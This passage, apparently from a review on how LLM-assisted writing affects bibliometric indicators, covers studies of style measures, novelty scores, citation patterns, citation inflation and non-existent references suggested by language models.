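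Cunningham and colleagues counted 139 promotional terms in 17 million abstracts from 2000 to 2024. The terms became more common in all 23 fields, and the rise quickened after 2022. However, "comprehensive" and "significant" are on lists of both promotional words and words that LLMs overuse. The indicator therefore rises when an LLM adds "comprehensive" while correcting an author's grammar, even though the author has not become more boastful.

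### Complex prose and publication

The validity of a style measure depends on what it correlates with, and that can differ between papers written with and without LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity as the Flesch score multiplied by −1, and checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of LLM assistance, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. This reversal appeared in all three repositories, and also when they measured syllables per word, participial clauses (as in "highlighting the need for further work") or promotional language.

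They explain the reversal by noting that, before LLMs, precise and elaborate prose took time and a command of the subject, so it was a rough sign of careful work. An LLM can now produce such prose for any paper, and they conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. LLM-assisted preprints had more complex prose on average, and *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same for abstracts of US research grants.

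Publication is an imperfect proxy for quality. A preprint posted in May 2024 had about a month to get into a journal, so good papers at slow journals counted as failures. Some authors never submit their preprints to journals, and acceptance by a weak journal counts as much as acceptance by a strong one. Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for the month and the field, but authors also differ in standing, and less established scientists have taken up LLMs faster. If editors and referees had come to distrust the LLM style, they would have rejected elaborate LLM-assisted papers more often, regardless of the quality of the research.

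The 2024 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, offered a cleaner test. All 7,243 went through review at the same time, and the rejected ones stayed visible along with about 28,000 referee reports. Kusumegi and colleagues used referees' scores instead of publication as the outcome and found the same reversal, so delay and unsubmitted papers can't explain it. However, referees still saw the prose, and complexity within the assisted group may partly reflect how much of the text an LLM wrote. If so, the low scores might be associated with heavy LLM use rather than with complex writing itself.

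The link between prose and review scores can also change because the referees change, not only because the papers do. To separate the two, Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, used 81,850 reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, all written by one family of LLMs from a single prompt in early 2025. The LLM reviewer's standard was the same for every year, so a change in the papers should show up in its scores as well. Zheng measured how many long words from outside the field's technical vocabulary each abstract contained. Moving from a typical abstract to one in the top tenth on this measure was associated with human scores 0.075 standard deviations higher in 2018–2020, but only 0.002 higher in 2023–2025. The LLM's scores were 0.109 standard deviations higher in the first period and 0.094 higher in the second.

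Human referees thus seem to have stopped rewarding long words. The same analysis of forty random word lists showed no comparable change. The decline is hard to date, though, because the yearly figures are noisy and the human coefficient had already dropped close to zero in 2020 before recovering. Zheng also withdrew several findings after further checks, including one based on a list of promotional words that turned out to be mostly ordinary vocabulary.

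Zheng found neither a reward nor a penalty for complexity in recent years. This is compatible with the reversal, because Zheng pooled assisted and unassisted papers. Suppose half of the plain papers and half of the complex papers submitted to a conference are assisted. Among unassisted papers, the conference accepts 30% of plain ones and 40% of complex ones, and among assisted papers these rates are swapped. It then accepts 35% of each kind overall, and an analysis that doesn't separate assisted from unassisted papers would find no link between complexity and acceptance.

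*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports a third pattern at the same conference: before 2024, acceptance was weakly associated with easier writing, and afterwards with a more difficult, professional tone in short sentences. When Zheng repeated that design on abstracts, the later association disappeared. The evidence that the relationship between writing style and acceptance changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for its current direction, and most of this evidence comes from one conference in one field.

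### Most averages show no break

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for changes across whole disciplines instead of links between individual papers and their outcomes. Apart from the shifts in about a thousand words, most of what they measured in full papers from 2015 to 2025 continued much as before. Technical terms made up a growing share of papers' vocabulary in all five disciplines, and the pace changed significantly only in physics, where it slowed slightly. The clearest exception was the number of computer science papers. The annual increase rose from about 1,000 to about 4,500 for papers from Asia, and from 1,200 to 3,500 for those from North America.

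Their test was a segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen year:

y = β₀ + β₁ × (year − 2015) + β₂ × max(0, year − 2022)

The last term is zero until 2022, so β₁ is the yearly change up to then and β₂ is how much the yearly change shifted afterwards. If β₂ is indistinguishable from zero, the earlier trend may have continued.

Bekkerman and colleagues measured lexical diversity by counting the different words in every stretch of 50 words and averaging the results. The fixed length matters because longer texts repeat more words and would otherwise score lower. In computer science, the measure rose by 0.0039 a year up to 2022 and by 0.0063 a year afterwards. The difference is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from no growth after 2022 to growth more than three times as fast as before.

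Topic diversity is the average distance between randomly chosen pairs of papers. Two papers have a distance of 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. In biomedicine the average distance fell faster after 2022, but Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of the similarity between papers came from standard text, such as licence notices, ethics statements and lists of contributor roles.

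For example, one paper might mention "neuron" and "mouse", and another "neuron" and "protein", with all terms equally frequent. In a case this simple, the distance is the square root of the share of each paper's terms that the other lacks, so it is √(1/2) = 0.71. If both journals then require a "conflict of interest" statement, and that phrase is as frequent as the other terms, the distance falls to √(1/3) = 0.58, although the papers' subjects haven't changed. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the biomedical decline disappeared. The fall in computer science was real, but it had begun by 2015, as the field concentrated on deep learning, and it slowed slightly after 2022.

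### How strong the evidence of continuity is

Bekkerman and colleagues used one average per year, which gave them eleven points for each line, only three of them after 2022. A test on so few points can miss a real change. They also required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing five disciplines at once. For lexical diversity, mathematics (p = 0.012) and physics (p = 0.013) narrowly missed this threshold but would have met the usual one of 0.05.

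The supplementary tables cover nine features of text and layout in five disciplines, and 15 of the 45 slopes changed significantly even at the strict threshold. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such change on average. Nine of the 15 were in the health and life sciences, where papers gained references, tables and figures faster than before. Three were in physics, where growth slowed or stopped after the pandemic years. Some of these changes surely have nothing to do with LLMs. The study's evidence for continuity is stronger for the language measures than for biomedical papers as a whole.

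Bekkerman and colleagues tested topic diversity at false break years from 2017 to 2021 and found no significant change in any discipline. They also tested directly for a faster decline after 2022 and found evidence against one in mathematics and computer science. In the health sciences, the evidence favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but only if they included 2025. The decline was also significant when they placed the break at 2023, which they attribute to the time biomedical papers take to come out. That lag would also delay any effect of LLMs on biomedicine. The estimated shortfall by 2025 was very small, 0.0014, compared with a fall of 0.016 in computer science over the decade.

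Segmented regression also assumes that a change begins in the chosen year and proceeds in a straight line, so it can fit poorly when the change starts later or speeds up. For example, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), about 4% of medRxiv preprints used an em dash in the discussion section each year through 2023, and the share then doubled in 2024 and reached 20.3% in 2025. If the line must start rising from 4% in 2022, the best fit rises by about four percentage points a year. This gives 8% for 2023, twice the observed figure, and only 16% for 2025.

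Monthly data help with some of this. Hubarava and Ineichen had 136 months of arXiv abstracts, 42 of them from November 2022 or later, and fitted a model with separate terms for a sudden jump and a change in slope:

y = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × (1 from November 2022, otherwise 0) + β₃ × months since then

Hubarava and Ineichen found significant changes in slope for readability and sentence structure in every group of papers. This does not contradict the results of Bekkerman and colleagues, who did not measure readability and worked with full texts. The monthly model can miss a temporary surge. Use of "delve", for example, rose steeply and then fell, and the model showed no significant change in its slope. To catch such surges, Hubarava and Ineichen also calculated the average distance between each measure and its earlier trend during 2023 and 2024.

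### Originality

The average distance between random pairs of papers is a poor way to detect repetition. Suppose a new paper is at a distance of 0.98 from each of 3,000 earlier papers. If it had instead closely followed one of them, at a distance of 0.70, its average distance would be lower by less than 0.0001. To find repetition, an analyst has to look for the closest match.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared passages from papers with passages from earlier papers on the same subject. They searched CORE, a database of open-access papers, for eight subjects from astrophysics to psychology, and took 300 papers per subject for each year from 2015 to 2025. They compared each paper with 3,000 from the previous five years, keeping that number fixed because a growing literature would offer more chances of a match even if nobody wrote differently.

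The researchers cut the papers into passages of 160 words and turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two passages matched if their embeddings were very close and they shared at least six distinctive terms. The researchers excluded pairs of passages with five consecutive words in common, which ruled out straightforward copying, and pairs from papers with an author in common.

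The matched share of a paper's text rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, a 3.1-fold increase. About a quarter of the 2025 papers contained at least one match. In a second database, Europe PMC, the share rose only 1.9-fold. The later paper cited the earlier one in about 5% of matched pairs.

The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so LLMs can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel think LLMs may have accelerated a convergence already under way. By 2025 more than 98% of the average paper's text still had no match. The papers were the first 300 that CORE's search returned, not a random sample, and CORE's holdings may change over time.

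Similar passages can express different ideas, so Doron-Arad and Mossel had one LLM summarise each passage in a sentence and another compare the summaries. Only 614 of 9,943 pairs (6%) made essentially the same claim, but the number of such pairs rose from about 26 a year in 2015–2020 to 139 in 2025. Repetition of ideas therefore also seems to have grown, from a very low level.

Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, define a paper's novelty as its average distance from the ten most similar papers of the previous two years, using embeddings of titles and abstracts. They analysed 13,847 articles and compared first authors at institutions in English-speaking countries with first authors elsewhere. After 2022, novelty scores for first authors elsewhere fell by 0.18 standard deviations, or about seven percentile points, relative to those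 for first authors in English-speaking countries. First authors elsewhere had scored higher before 2023, so the gap mostly closed. Safari and Babaei rescaled the scores within each year, so their results can't show whether novelty fell overall. The estimate for authors who published in both periods was less precise.

An LLM can lower a paper's embedding-based novelty score by putting an unusual idea into the field's usual phrases, because an embedding reflects both a text's subject and its wording. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, found that LLM-assisted papers in health informatics lay closer to the centre of their topics than other papers did. They point out that a paper can use the field's normal language and still contain a new method or result.

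### Convergence on American English

If LLMs move papers towards a common style, papers whose authors' own English is furthest from that style should change most. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, using 5.65 million Scopus papers from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They embedded titles and abstracts to measure each paper's similarity to papers from the same field and year whose authors all worked in the United States. They then compared papers containing typical LLM words with other papers in the same journal and year.

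Compared with 2022, the LLM-assisted papers were 0.15% more similar to American ones in 2023 and 0.4% more similar in 2024. Average similarity was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the shift by 2024 was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was larger for teams from a single country, for countries whose languages are far from English and for journals with low impact factors. Authors in these groups probably had the least access to language help. When a paper had to contain at least two words typical of LLMs to count as assisted, the effect was smaller and appeared only in 2024.

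The life sciences are another example of subject matter affecting a measure of style. Similarity to American papers fell in that field in 2023, and Filimonovic and colleagues suggest this was because research on COVID-19, which had given many countries a common subject, was declining. Comparing papers within the same journal and year reduces this problem but can't remove it, because papers in the same journal also cover different subjects.

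### Topic maps

Analysts map topics in two main ways. Co-word analysis links terms that appear in the same papers and treats dense clusters of links as topics. Newer methods embed abstracts and group those that lie close together. *Mapping the Web of Science* (2026) argues that abstracts suit this method because they are descriptive, full of keywords and almost formulaic. If so, more uniform phrasing might even help by leaving subject matter as the main difference between texts.

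Lepori and colleagues worry that if LLMs favour combinations of terms that are already common in a field, topics could look more stable than they are, and new or interdisciplinary work would be harder to spot. LLMs could also introduce words unrelated to the content and make a topic seem to change. Bekkerman and colleagues found steady growth in technical terms, which suggests that generic LLM words have not displaced the vocabulary that topic maps depend on, but doesn't show whether the same terms still occur together.

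Lepori and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether LLM editing changes how papers are mapped. An LLM would revise a set of papers, and the maps of the original and revised versions would then be compared. Since the research is identical in both, any difference between the maps would come from the wording. The same design would work for novelty scores, where nearly all the evidence so far comes from comparing different papers from different years.

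### Single papers and averages

An indicator can stop distinguishing between papers while its average stays the same. Suppose half of a field's papers are written carefully and have a lexical diversity of 0.84, and the other half are written carelessly and have 0.76, so the average is 0.80. If every author then has an LLM revise the text and all the papers score between 0.79 and 0.81, the average is still about 0.80. A segmented regression on the average would find no break, but lexical diversity could no longer be used to tell who had written carefully.

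Experiments on creative writing show a similar difference between individual texts and the collection. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes one by Doshi and Hauser in which people who could use ideas from an LLM wrote better but more similar stories. Scoring each story separately would have shown only the improvement.

Bekkerman and colleagues did not connect their measures to the quality or fate of individual papers, so their results can't rule out that the measures have lost meaning. Kusumegi and colleagues did this for writing complexity and found that what complexity indicates about a paper depends on whether an LLM helped write it. An analyst who wants to know whether computer science is narrowing can still use average distances between papers after removing boilerplate. A funder who ranks applicants by the novelty of their abstracts lacks these safeguards, because a language edit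 may lower an applicant's score without changing the research.

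## Citations chosen with the help of AI

An LLM can change the measures of a paper's own text by rewriting its abstract, and it can add to other papers' citation counts by suggesting references. In a March 2026 survey of more than 10,000 researchers, nearly half reported frequent use of AI for gathering information and editing, as Cokyasar notes in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026). Some of the works that LLMs suggest do not exist. Citations to real works are also hard to interpret, because a database records them the same way whether the author has known the work for years or first saw its title in a chatbot's answer.

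### What the citation acknowledges

Suppose a nutrition researcher has finished a draft and asks a chatbot for a source to support one sentence about how common vitamin D deficiency is. The chatbot suggests a real survey of blood samples. The survey gains one citation whether the researcher reads it, skims it, or never opens it before citing it. The table compares these cases with Merton's account, in which a citation acknowledges an intellectual debt, and the constructivist account, in which it helps to persuade readers.

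| What the researcher did | As an acknowledgement | As persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Read the survey | Fits if the survey informed the paper | Fits, because the researcher judged that it supports the sentence |
| Skimmed it | Fits for the one figure taken from it | Mostly fits, though the researcher may have missed something that weakens the claim |
| Never opened it | Doesn't fit, because the researcher took nothing from it | Fits only loosely, because the model picked it and the researcher let it stand |

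The researcher wrote the sentence before reading the survey, and so owes the survey an intellectual debt only if its figures led to a change in the paper. But in Merton's account, citations also give recognition to the source of a finding. If the chatbot finds the little-known paper that first reported the finding, citing it is fairer than citing the famous review the researcher remembered.

Long before LLMs, authors cited works they had not read, as the recurring citation misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied suggest. A copied reference came from the list of someone who may have read the work. An LLM's suggestion comes from patterns in many reference lists and other texts, so it is closer to a summary of what people already cite. This is less of a problem for the constructivist account, since a reference can impress a referee no matter who picked it. Even so, a high citation count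 would no longer show that many authors had found a work useful for their arguments, since chatbots might simply have suggested it often.

A reference list doesn't show which of the three cases applies, so researchers have studied which references LLMs suggest on their own and how authors' reference lists change after the authors start using LLMs.

### What LLMs suggest from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, replaced the in-text citations in 166 machine learning papers with blanks and asked GPT-4, without a search tool, to suggest a work for each one. About 64% of its suggestions matched a real work. These resembled the papers' own references in many ways, including publication venue, but their median citation count was 1,326 higher. The gap remained after the team controlled for publication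 year, title length, number of authors and venue. When the team repeated the request, the lists overlapped by only 17% on average, so two authors who ask the same question may get different works, though both sets will probably be highly cited.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment covering all fields. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Fewer than half of the 274,951 suggestions matched a database record, though the matching was strict and probably missed some real works. About 90% of the matched works were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate among the papers' actual references. The suggestions included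 more books, which tend to collect many citations, but the journal articles among them were also unusually well cited. Their median publication year was the same as that of the actual references, so age doesn't explain the gap.

Both teams connect the result to what Merton called the Matthew effect, in which famous work gets more credit because it is famous. Human authors also produce this effect, and the experiments measure how much stronger it is when a model chooses the citations.

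This is probably because the training text of LLMs repeats the details of highly cited papers many times, in reference lists, blogs and course notes. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 were real papers with some details wrong, and 17 did not exist. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. It began to improve markedly at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced the entries almost word for word. The sample is small and comes from one discipline, but the pattern fits the larger experiments.

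Checking references suggested by AI is necessary, but it makes the remaining list more concentrated on famous work. An author who deletes every suggestion that can't be found is left mainly with the works the model reproduces most reliably, which are the most cited ones. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues found a hint of this effect. When GPT-4 invented a reference, the work cited in the original paper tended to be less well known.

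Gender, ethnicity and country, as well as fame, could skew a model's suggestions. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models' suggestions showed weaker gender, ethnic and country biases than real citations do, or even corrected them slightly. But research led by women tends to be cited less than comparable research led by men, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*. A preference for highly cited work could carry some of that difference into a model's suggestions, even if authors' names had no effect on them.

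### The tone of citations

An LLM that fills in a citation often writes the sentence around it as well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested this with 1,746 papers from three computational linguistics conferences held in 2025. They removed 63,944 citation sentences, one at a time, leaving the sentences on either side. They then asked six models to name as many works as the original sentence had cited and to write a replacement. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not recall the missing sentences.

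A separate LLM labelled each original and replacement sentence without seeing which work it cited. A supporting citation uses a work as evidence or follows its approach. A contrasting one disputes a work, presents it as a competitor or claims to improve on it. The rest only mention a work, for example as background.

| | Original sentences | Replacements by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21% | 20–41% |
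| Contrasting | 19% | 11–17% |
| Citations to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |

When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases and supporting in 12.5% to 31%. Supporting sentences became contrasting in 4% to 8% of cases. One paper originally cited a study showing that LLMs fail to use theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, when they make decisions. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper in its place and wrote that LLMs can show such abilities.

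An LLM judge might simply read LLM prose as friendlier. To test this, three people labelled a sample of 90 sentences, and the judge agreed with the majority on 73% of them. For the 77 sentences that GPT-5.1 had replaced, the people's labels also showed a fall in contrasting citations, from 26% to 18%. The fall therefore seems real, but the percentages depend on who does the labelling, and a second LLM judge put the models' share of contrasting citations at only 5% to 10%.

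The models' caution does not seem to come from seeing only two neighbouring sentences. Contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11% when GPT-5.1 received the whole paragraph, and when it received the abstract too. In a sample where a third of the original sentences were contrasting, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were, with or without live web search.

The models again tended to choose famous works, which had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works human authors chose for the same type of citation. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and for two models it reversed. Human authors tend to argue with recent, less cited work, and the models' contrasting citations were to papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than theirs. Some of this age gap is unavoidable for models whose training ended before the papers came out, but contrasting citations still showed the largest age gap when Liu, Chen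 and colleagues counted only cited works from before 2024. These comparisons exclude suggestions that matched no database record, which made up about 60% of the weakest model's suggestions.

Tone doesn't affect a plain citation count, but it would affect measures of disagreement in a field. If models wrote a quarter of all citation sentences, with 11% of them contrasting, and people wrote the rest at the usual 19%, the field's share of contrasting citations would fall to 17% even if nobody had changed their mind. This calculation assumes authors accept the sentences as the model wrote them. An author who asks an LLM to polish a critical sentence has already decided what to criticise, and the experiment didn't test that case.

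Models almost never suggest self-citations, so using them to choose references could make some citation counts more trustworthy. However, a close collaborator's work is often the most relevant, so a reference list without it isn't necessarily better. Liu, Chen and colleagues could use their co-authorship network to trace links for only about a quarter of the human citations, mostly those of established researchers.

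### What authors cite after they start using LLMs

Kusumegi and colleagues examined published reference lists instead. They linked the preprints in their three repositories to OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and obtained 101.6 million citations. They compared LLM users with similar authors before and after adoption, as they had done for output.

| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN | All |
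|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to books | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% | +11.9% |
| Median age of references, in years | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| Citation impact of the works cited | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% | −2.3% |

The SSRN changes in books and citation impact are small enough to be due to chance. The other changes are towards younger and slightly less cited work, the opposite of what the experiments found. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that LLMs help researchers discover a wider range of literature.

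That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the figures support. A younger paper has had less time to collect citations. If a typical reference is eight years old and gathers citations at a steady rate, one 0.38 years younger will have about 5% fewer. The measured fall was 2.3%, so the cited works may be as prominent for their age as before, or more so. The averages also don't show whether different authors now cite a wider spread of papers or have all moved to the same recent ones.

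The difficulty of dating adoption inflated the same team's productivity figures but should matter less here, because the average age of a reference list doesn't depend on how many papers an author posts. The 11.9% figure for books may be less reliable. It comes from a regression meant for counts, and an author who posts more papers will cite more books in total, so part of the 11.9% could reflect higher output unless the model allowed for this. Authors may also adopt LLMs when they move to a newer subject, which would make their references more recent whether or not a chatbot had suggested any. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause.

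A second source of evidence doesn't rely on detecting LLM text. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The study used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, including which search engine had sent the reader. After the launch, readers coming from Bing opened books at a rate 26.3% higher than expected from the behavior of readers coming from Google. The papers they opened were 0.18 years younger and had fewer citations. Because the change affected a whole search engine at a known date, individual authors' reasons for adopting an LLM can't explain the result. But many Bing users probably never used the chatbot, and the records cover views and downloads, not citations.

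### Why the experiments and the field data differ

Nobody reviews the model's suggestions in the experiments, but in practice authors reject some, and most of their references may not come from a model at all. Suppose one reference in twenty came directly from a model whose choices had three times as many citations as the author's own. The geometric mean citation count of the list would rise by about 6% (3^0.05 ≈ 1.06). Kusumegi and colleagues found a small fall, so either very few references came directly from a model's memory in the period they studied, or other changes outweighed their effect.

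Another difference is live search, which lets a chatbot find papers published after it was trained. The Bing data come from a tool with search. The experiments that measured the preference for famous work used models without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues did test search, but they measured tone, not how well known the chosen works were. They also cite evidence that LLM agents still rely on memory when they can search, so search may weaken the preference without removing it.

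The studies also cover different fields and years. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core fields of AI research, while Liu, Chen and colleagues took all their papers from those fields. The preprint data stop in June 2024, before AI research assistants that run long literature searches on their own were common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) suggests that AI search and such assistants, which generate references from live web content, may explain why invented references spread later than LLM writing did. If so, researchers in the preprint data mostly used LLMs for prose and found their references in other ways. Their reference lists would then be weak evidence of what authors cite in late 2026.

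The experiments are good evidence that models favour famous papers when they suggest citations from memory, since the result holds across models, fields and methods. The field data are a better guide to actual citation counts, which had changed little by mid-2024.

### Whether assisted papers get more citations

If LLM assistance also makes papers more likely to be cited, it will directly raise their authors' indicators. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of LLM-modified text in 144,930 papers from the publisher PLOS and the Nature group of journals. They treated a paper as highly assisted if its share was higher than in 95% of the publisher's papers from before ChatGPT. They paired each highly assisted paper with a lower-share paper from the same journal and discipline whose authors had similar records.

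In PLOS journals, the highly assisted papers averaged about 1.7 citations in their first year and the others about 1.3, when the team's logarithmic averages are converted back to citation counts. In the Nature journals, the figures were 7.9 and 7.1. In regressions that compared papers from the same month, papers with higher scores also had more citations.

The labels are rough, however. By design, 5% of papers from before ChatGPT score above the threshold. Only 11% of the later Nature papers do, so nearly half of those high-scoring papers might have scored as highly without any AI. The lower-scoring group must also contain many papers with some LLM help. Both errors would make a real difference between the groups look smaller. But Zhang and colleagues point out that high scores may partly reflect professional editing or the conventions of a discipline, which might be associated with more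 citations regardless of AI use.

Feng and colleagues compared citations to AI-assisted and other papers in a sample of 69,209 from health informatics. The assisted papers had fewer citations in total, but they were also newer. When the team counted citations over the same period after publication, up to 24 months, they found no consistent difference. This is a little surprising, because the assisted papers had appeared in journals with higher impact factors on average.

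Any citation advantage of papers written in an LLM-like style may come partly from the kind of author who writes that way. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that papers containing typical LLM words had collected more citations than the world average for years before LLMs existed. Their advantage shrank slightly in 2023. This may be because LLMs had spread the words to more ordinary papers. It may also be because papers with these words became more common during the year, so more of them were recent and had less time to collect citations.

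Subject matter could also produce an advantage, since researchers in fast-moving fields may adopt new tools sooner and their papers attract citations quickly. Comparing papers within a discipline removes only some of this effect. Clearer prose is another possible cause, and the only one of these that would mean the LLM itself increased citations. Isolating it would require having an LLM edit a random half of a set of finished papers and tracking citations to both halves. Until then, a difference of roughly 10% to 30% in one study and none in another is weak grounds for adjusting anyone's citation count.

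The much larger citation advantage that Hao and colleagues reported is for AI as a research method, not as a writing aid.

### Citation inflation

LLMs could raise citation counts even if they had no influence on which works authors choose. Suppose a field published 1,000 papers last year with 30 references each. This year its researchers publish 20% more papers, and the reference lists are 10% longer:

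last year: 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 citations

this year: 1,200 × 33 = 39,600 citations = 1.32 × 30,000

Suppose the number of papers rises from 1,000 to 1,200 and their reference lists become 10% longer. If the same share of references goes to existing work, that work receives 32% more citations, although nobody has found it more useful. Part of the rise is temporary, because the 200 extra papers will eventually also be cited. Once the literature that authors can cite has also grown by 20%, the average paper receives 1.32 ÷ 1.20 = 1.10 times as many citations as before. This remaining 10% increase comes from the longer reference lists and lasts.

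These growth rates are invented, and in engineering the real ones have been much smaller. Cokyasar compared 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals with their earlier trends and found that the number of articles and the length of reference lists both stayed within 4% of the predictions for 2023 to 2025. Even if both had been 4% above trend, total citations would have been about 8% above it. The study covers a fixed list of prominent journals, so it would miss growth in new or minor ones. There is some evidence of longer lists in other fields. Bekkerman and colleagues found that references per paper grew faster than before in the health and life sciences. Feng and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers in health informatics had longer and more varied lists than unassisted ones.

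Field normalisation removes a rise that all papers in a field share, because each paper's count and the field average grow by the same 32%. Indicators without this correction drift upwards. With a 32% rise, a researcher whose five papers have 20, 9, 4, 3 and 0 citations would have about 26, 12, 5, 4 and 0, and their h-index would rise from 3 to 4. A journal's impact factor would rise from 8.0 to about 10.6. Comparing either number with its value from five years earlier would be misleading.

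Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its category corrects for a rise in citations less well when the rise is uneven within a field. Suppose a database puts two specialties of equal size in one category, each specialty cites only its own papers, and papers in both average 10 citations. If LLMs raise citations by 32% in one specialty and not at all in the other, the averages become 13.2 and 10, and the category average becomes 11.6. Papers in the first specialty now score 1.14 on average and those in the second 0.86, so an average department in the second would appear to have fallen 14% below the world average without any change in its work. Narrower categories would reduce the error.

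Normalisation also doesn't remove any shift towards famous papers, because dividing every paper's count by the same average leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Imagine a field of 100 papers with 1,000 citations, where ten famous papers have 60 each and the other ninety share 400. Total citations then rise by 320, or 32%. The table shows three ways those extra citations could be distributed.

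| Share of the extra citations that goes to the famous papers | Citations per famous paper | Normalised score | Citations per other paper | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 60.0 | 6.00 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| 60%, as before | 79.2 | 6.00 | 5.9 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 88.8 | 6.73 | 4.8 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 76.0 | 5.76 | 6.2 | 0.47 |

In the 90% row, the ordinary papers' citations rise slightly, but their normalised score falls by almost a fifth, so an evaluator would wrongly see a decline in their influence. The experiments with models working from memory point towards this row, while the preprint data, taken at face value, point towards the 50% row.

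An indicator that records only whether a paper is in the top 10% of its field would be the same in every row, because the same ten papers stay on top. It would change only if LLMs moved some papers above others in the ranking, for instance because a title was easy for a model to memorize.

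## References to works that do not exist

LLMs invent some of the references they suggest, and authors have published many of these invented references, although a reference is assumed to point to a real work. The total is uncertain because the estimates from the two largest audits differ by a factor of more than twenty.

A non-existent reference, often called a hallucinated, phantom or ghost reference, names a work that nobody wrote. The table compares it with three other errors that are easily mistaken for it.

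| Error | Invented example | What receives the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent reference | A survey of vitamin D in nurses that nobody carried out | No real work |
| Misprint | A real survey, with page 171 printed as 117 | Normally the survey |
| Wrong details | The same survey, with two co-authors who had no part in it | The survey, if a database still recognises it |
| Wrong claim | The same survey, listed correctly, after a sentence it doesn't support | The survey |

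Searching for a reference's title can show that the work does not exist, but it cannot show that a claim is wrong. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes wrong claims as more common than non-existent references and harder to detect.

There is no sharp line between non-existent references and references with wrong details. Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, speaks of "Frankenstein" citations, which models assemble from pieces of genuine ones (Longreads, 2026). *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports that Google Scholar once notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. An auditor who allows for a lot of garbling would call this a bad reference to the preprint, and a stricter one would say the work doesn't exist.

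Failing to find a cited work doesn't prove that it doesn't exist, because it may be a book chapter that no database covers. LLMs are also not the only source of false references. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Aaron Tay (2025), describes one attributed to two researchers who had published on similar subjects. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 cited it, before ChatGPT existed. Anyone estimating the effect of LLMs therefore has to subtract the errors that authors were already making.

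### Why LLMs invent references

An LLM without a search tool builds a reference from details that tend to occur together, and no step compares the result with a list of real papers. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of six details right, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole reference right 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Niimi found that LLMs are more accurate when citing famous papers.

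In the broadest comparison of models writing from memory, Naser (2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*) asked ten models for references in four fields. He looked up all 69,557 results in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, confirmed 40,529 and classed the rest (41.7%) as hallucinated. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of the references counted in those rates are real works with wrong details. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest record, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. He accepted scores of 80 or more. About 58% of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79. When he had another model check 75 references from this band on the web, it found that 71 were real. If the whole band counts as real, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates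 for individual models range from 9.3% to 23.8%. Only 6% of the rejected references did not resemble any indexed work, so the models mostly distorted real papers.

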